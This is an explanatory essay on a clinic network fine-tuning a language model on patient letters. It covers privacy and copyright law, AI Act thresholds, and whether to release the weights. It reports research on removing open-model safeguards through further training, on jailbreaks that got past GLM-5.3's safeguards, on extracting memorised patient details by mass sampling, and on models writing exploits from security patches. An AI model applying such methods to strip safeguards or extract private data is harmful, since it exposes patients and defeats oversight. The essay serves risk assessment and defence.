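The network may also have a problem if the provider broke the law when training the base model. If personal data remains in the model, the EDPB expects a developer who deploys it to have appropriately checked how the provider trained it, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough when the planned use is riskier. If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation, so the provider's earlier violation should not affect that operation.

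The HmbBfDI calls this check almost impossible for large language models, because nobody can fully document training data from the open internet. The law firm Simmons & Simmons also expects it to take considerable effort (*Do LLMs actually store data?*). The network can at least save the model card, the provider's training summary and a dated search for rulings against the provider. With a fully open model, it could also check the training data.

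### Whether weights contain copies of works

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, where the answer depends on whether the weights contain a copy of a work. In November 2025, two courts gave apparently opposite answers within a week of each other.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, which made the weights a reproduction under copyright law even though they store only numbers. It also held that the exception for text and data mining does not cover such memorisation, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the answers. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

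In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued in the High Court in London that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but she held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

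The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich court had model answers that closely matched the lyrics, while the model in the London case, on the evidence before the court, did not contain the photographs. Both outcomes fit the book experiments described earlier, since the same model can memorise one work almost completely and another hardly at all. The courts also applied different national laws. Neither ruling is a safe basis for a long-term decision without checking what the higher courts have done.

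Under the Munich court's reasoning, if a model's weights contain a copy of a song, a developer who downloads them presumably makes another copy. Cooley notes that copyright cases over training have generally targeted the companies that build models, not their customers, so the practical risk to a clinic is probably small. The ruling also supports the EDPB's general approach, because the court looked at the model's output and did not treat the numerical form of the weights as decisive. But the ruling interpreted copyright law, and a court deciding the patient's case would have to apply the GDPR.

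### When fine-tuning makes a developer a provider

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model and adopt a copyright policy, among other duties. A developer that heavily modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version. The Act sets no threshold for this, but the European Commission proposed one in guidelines in July 2025, under which a developer becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

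The network is far below this threshold. If each training example has 4,000 tokens of notes and an 800-token letter, three passes through 40,000 examples come to 576 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Since the model is the same size in both cases, the network would need to train on roughly 5 trillion tokens, nearly 9,000 times as many as it plans to use, to reach a third of the original training compute.

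A developer that doesn't know how much computing the provider used can compare its own with a third of $10^{23}$ operations, as long as the original is not one of the most powerful models, for which the figure is higher. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the network's run would use

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(5.76\times10^{8})\approx 2.8\times10^{19},$$

less than a thousandth of that limit. A developer above the threshold would have to meet the provider's duties only for its modification, for example by documenting the new training data. The threshold is guidance, and the Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

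Under the Act, these duties follow the same timetable as the training summary described earlier. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models must comply by August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Cooley explains that they do not have to supply certain technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption applies only if the weights are public under a free and open licence. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require very large users to get separate permission, as Llama's does. The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

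The exemption is of little use to the network. It excuses the provider from producing documentation that a downstream developer might have wanted to read, and it does not change the network's own duties to patients under the GDPR.

Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, whatever the size of the model. They could apply if the software began recommending treatments and counted as a medical device. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules, so the network should check the current dates before adding such a feature.

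### Health privacy in the United States

An American patient would have a weaker claim to deletion. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets patients see their records and request corrections but gives them no general right to have records deleted. It applies to most healthcare providers and insurers, and to companies that handle patient data for them.

HIPAA does not cover properly de-identified data. A clinic can de-identify its letters by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and all dates more precise than a year, provided it doesn't know of any way to identify patients from what remains. It can also have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Letters de-identified in either way are much safer to train on. HIPAA has no rule for when weights trained on identifiable letters become protected health information.

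If they do, a stolen adapter could be a reportable breach. The clinic would have to notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the theft. This duty covers only unsecured information, so it generally would not apply if the clinic had properly encrypted the adapter and the thief did not also get the key.

Under California's consumer privacy law, since 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This is much closer to the EDPB's view than to Hamburg's earlier one. The law largely exempts medical information covered by HIPAA, so it would rarely help a clinic's patient. It matters more to a company outside healthcare that fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages.

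## How public weights affect safety, and when to publish them

The clinic network can delete its adapter because it knows where every copy is. If it published the adapter on Hugging Face, strangers could download it within minutes. If a deletion request arrived the next day, the network could take down the page and destroy its own copies, but it couldn't make anyone else delete theirs.

### What changes on release

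Mistakes become just as hard to undo. Suppose the network publishes its model and doctors then notice that it tends to leave out penicillin allergies. The network can correct its own copy that day, but a practice that has already downloaded the model will keep producing faulty letters until someone hears about the problem and installs the new version. The network won't know which practices to warn, because it has no list of who is using the model.

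In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same point about much more powerful systems. It says that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model. Further training can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks, their safeguards hardly interfered.

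Someone who downloads a model's weights also does not get the controls that its developer uses around it. In the network's case, software checks every draft for other patients' phone numbers, and a doctor reads each letter before it goes out.

### What researchers and defenders gain

Public weights let outsiders study a model for as long as they like without asking the developer. Much of the evidence on backdoors and memorisation depends on this access, including two experiments that a hosted chat window would not have allowed. Cooper and colleagues needed exact probabilities to measure how much of a book a model had memorised, and CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's filters, so it could trace the model's refusals to the weights.

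Public weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about how far that example generalises. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

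For a small clinic network, Papadatos is probably right. Hugging Face had engineers who could act on the model's findings the same day. A clinic may have one person who looks after the server between other jobs, so it would benefit mainly through its software suppliers, if they use such models to find flaws and send out updates.

### How far open-weight models trail on cyberattacks

The danger from releasing a capable model depends partly on what attackers could already do without it. AISI therefore measures how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of closed ones. In July 2026, it put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

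The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. They range from tasks suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience to tasks that require an expert with ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

The higher figure comes from simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, the model must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stop making progress because it loses track of a long task, even if it has the skill for the next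 step.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model separately and reached a similar result. It found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks it first among open-weight models on a combined index of hacking tests.

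| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The October figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened, because Epoch AI used different tests and a different model. A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the leading models are. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

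The difference was still large that month, when both institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. Another test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

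AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex cyberattack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. It also reports that this is the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model.

A model's success in a simulation overstates the danger to a well-run network. The Last Ones was built with a route for the attacker, has no defenders, and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. It resembles a clinic with an unpatched server and nobody reading the alerts more than it resembles a bank.

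Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before they send the finished update to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Clinics can't install an update before it is released, so part of the remedy is for software makers to shorten that delay. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the best hosted models, attackers could be running the equivalent of today's best hosted models on their own machines by mid-2027.

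### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Since people can train away the safeguards in a public model, some researchers have tried to prevent it from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the pretraining data to remove biology text that could help someone develop a weapon. They measured the effect with harmless questions that require related knowledge.

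Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check and went straight into the training set. A small classifier then examined the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. It needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the first check.

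The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on general tests. On the biology questions, the filtered models did no better than chance when they evaluated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted this for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. In earlier studies, several hundred steps had consistently been enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

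The effect of harmless training matters more to an ordinary developer. Circuit breaking, one of the added safeguards, scrambles a model's internal activity when a prompt touches on a forbidden subject. This safeguard quickly stopped working when the team trained the model on Wikipedia text, but the same training did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. That result is encouraging, but the clinic network plans to train on about 576 million tokens, nearly twice as many as in this test.

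#### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it receives at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, although they had never learned the material. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods work better together. But neither method, nor the two combined, held up when the attacker both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model would probably add little in such a case, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it.

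Filtering also seems to work better at removing knowledge than at preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. A developer therefore can't rely on filtered pretraining data to keep a model refusing such requests.

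The models were also small and had no chat training. The questions tested factual recall, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon. For a determined attacker, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to obtain, and note that the question set and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

This last point makes filtering more promising for patient records than for biology. An attacker can collect papers on viruses and teach a model what the filter removed, but can't get the network's letters. If a patient's phone number never enters the training set, further training on other text won't recover it. The run-time weakness can even be useful, because retrieval relies on a model's ability to work with facts it was never trained on.

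### Testing tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive deliberate changes to the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe 16 unsolved problems in areas from training data to evaluation and monitoring models after release. They find little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models. Several of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, which illustrates how hard evaluation is.

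A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. Even then, one attack on the models' internal activity improved their scores on multiple-choice questions but not when they judged each answer separately. The team suspects that the models had picked up tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

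The amount of training an attacker can do also matters. A safeguard that survives 100 training steps may fail after 1,000, and researchers use such different settings that their results are hard to compare. Like a canary audit, a tampering test covers only the attacks that someone tried, so other attacks could do more damage. A provider that calls its model tamper-resistant should at least report the type of attack, the amount of training, the data, and the results with and without helpful text in the prompt.

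O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had explained exactly what it removed or how it checked the result. Casper and colleagues conclude that a science of open-weight safety will require openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

These technical questions became a political dispute when Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July 2026. It performed nearly as well as the best American models and cost far less. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation.

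*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that Microsoft and 24 other organisations signed on 24 July, urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and public institutions use advanced AI without paying the highest prices, and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also suffer break-ins or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

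Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

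Amodei disagreed with the signatories about who gains from wide access. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

Both sides had money at stake. Several signatories sell the hardware or hosting that open models run on, and Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face depend on such models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. The controls on chips and distillation that Amodei proposed would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, whatever his motives.

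Commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's position, however. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed the letter by 2 August. They included OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models. Google also signed, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that declined. OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter proposes no obligations for closed models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

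The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. Neither wants a general ban on open weights, both accept that developers can't recall them, and both favour targeted measures against unlawful distillation. They disagree mainly about whether a developer must pass a safety test before releasing a very capable model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems aren't inherently less secure and that rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Amodei's proposal largely answers that objection because it would apply the same test to closed models. However, a developer that can't monitor or withdraw its model might reasonably have to meet a higher standard.

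Evidence from the following months doesn't clearly support either side. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who has worked on Ai2's open models, wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and little had changed in the month after its release. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely keeps to the earlier judgement but admits to being nervous about it. The October disclosures show that people are finding many more flaws, but not how many attackers used open-weight models. They also provide no evidence about biology, the area that worries Amodei most.

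Amodei has the better argument on testing. Access probably helps attackers more in some fields and defenders more in others, and a developer that tests too late can't recall the published weights. He would require tests only for sufficiently capable models, so a clinic's letter-drafting model should be exempt.

### Staged and restricted release

A developer can choose a middle course between full release and complete secrecy by releasing a model in stages or giving access only to people it has checked. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it tested the model with selected security partners. It then published all the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

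The delay apparently did little to improve the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but the result is consistent with what AISI found with earlier open-weight models.

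Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, giving it to trusted defenders in April through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The defenders had almost five months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Anthropic could also have withdrawn access from anyone who misused the model, an option Z.ai gave up when it published the weights.

Such a head start loses value as others catch up. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were already too close behind for limits on a single model to contain these abilities. That is a good argument about hacking skills, which several companies can develop independently, but it doesn't apply to the clinic network's letters, because no other company has them.

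### The clinic network's choice

Suppose the fine-tuned model works well and another hospital asks for a copy. The network could publish the full weights, publish only the adapter, give selected researchers access, or keep the model private.

| Option | Added risk of misuse | Risk to patients | Scientific benefit | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Small | Anyone can try to extract details, without limit | Others can study and reuse the model | No |
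| Adapter only | Small | The same | The same, with a smaller download | No |
| Vetted access on the network's server | Very small | Limited and logged | Approved researchers can run experiments | Yes, apart from what they have already seen |
| Private | None | Theft or misuse by staff | Only what the network reports | Yes |

#### What the model would add to existing risks

The first consideration is marginal harm, the additional harm that publishing the weights would make possible. An 8-billion-parameter model that drafts letters would give an attacker no useful new hacking or biological skills. Its refusals may be weaker than the base model's, but people can already download medical models that refuse far less.

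Someone could still use the model to forge a convincing letter, perhaps to obtain a prescription or support an insurance claim, because it has learned how this network's doctors write. This adds little risk, since forgers can already imitate a letter with any good chatbot and one real example.

If its capabilities were the only concern, the model would be safe enough to publish. But the patients' details are not available anywhere else, so the model would be the only source of any leak.

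#### Why publishing only the adapter doesn't help

An adapter seems safer to publish because it is a small file that does nothing by itself. But anyone can download the base model and combine the two. Publishing the merged weights instead would not hide the adapter either. If the base weights are $W_0$ and the published ones are $W=W_0+BA$, subtraction recovers the adapter's whole contribution:

$$W-W_0=BA.$$

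Both forms therefore expose the same information from the letters. Rounding the merged weights to four bits would make the difference less precise, but that isn't a reliable way to protect patients.

#### How much an extraction test can establish

Publishing the weights also removes the limits that protect the private model. Suppose that, with the right prompt, the model would write a certain patient's phone number once in 100,000 attempts. Someone with a stolen account limited to 100 drafts a day would need almost three years on average. Someone with a copy of the weights and a graphics card that produces ten short answers a second would need about three hours.

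The canary audit can't rule out rare leaks. If each of the 10,000 patients had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure, publication would expose one of them on average. An audit with 200 canary patients would detect a leak at that rate only about 2% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{200}\approx 2\%.$$

To rule out such a rate with 95% confidence, the network would need about 30,000 canary patients. At four letters each, they would add 120,000 letters to a training set of 40,000, and the audit's result would no longer apply to the original model. A clean audit is enough for a tool behind a login, where the network can respond to a leak by switching off the adapter, but not for a release that the network can never reverse.

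Differential privacy is a better basis for publication because its guarantee still holds after the weights are released. The network should consider publishing a model trained on real letters only if it has the patient-level guarantee described earlier, with an epsilon of at most 1. With only 10,000 patients, a model trained this way would probably write much worse letters. The network would also need a legal basis for releasing the model, and patients may reasonably object even if the mathematics is sound.

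#### Vetted access

If the other hospital wants to study the model, its researchers could send prompts to the network's server under a contract. The network would approve each project, require invented patients in the prompts, limit the number of requests and close the accounts when the work ended. Researchers who need to examine the weights could submit a program for the network to run, and the network would check the results for patients' details before handing them over.

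Sending the researchers a copy under contract is much closer to publication than giving them access through the server. Even trustworthy researchers could lose a laptop, and the network could not disable the missing copy. Access through the server may still disclose patients' details to outsiders, so the network needs to settle its legal basis and complete the canary audit before allowing it.

#### What the network can publish safely

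The other hospital may not need the model, because one trained on its own letters would suit its doctors better. It could learn more from the network's training settings, software, invented test cases and results, including any failed runs. Casper and colleagues want more of this kind of openness. Someone should check the examples and error reports for text from real letters before sharing them.

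The network should therefore keep the adapter private and publish the method. If other clinics want a working model, the network can train a second adapter entirely on invented letters. An unmodified model could draft these letters from invented cases, and doctors could correct them. The private adapter should not draft them, because it might copy in real details.

The network would still need to run the refusal and quality tests on this second adapter, without its own filters, because other clinics may not have them. It could give the adapter to two or three partner clinics for a month, fix the problems they find, and then publish signed files with a description of known faults. It could also publish the invented letters, so that anyone who downloads the adapter can read all of its training data.
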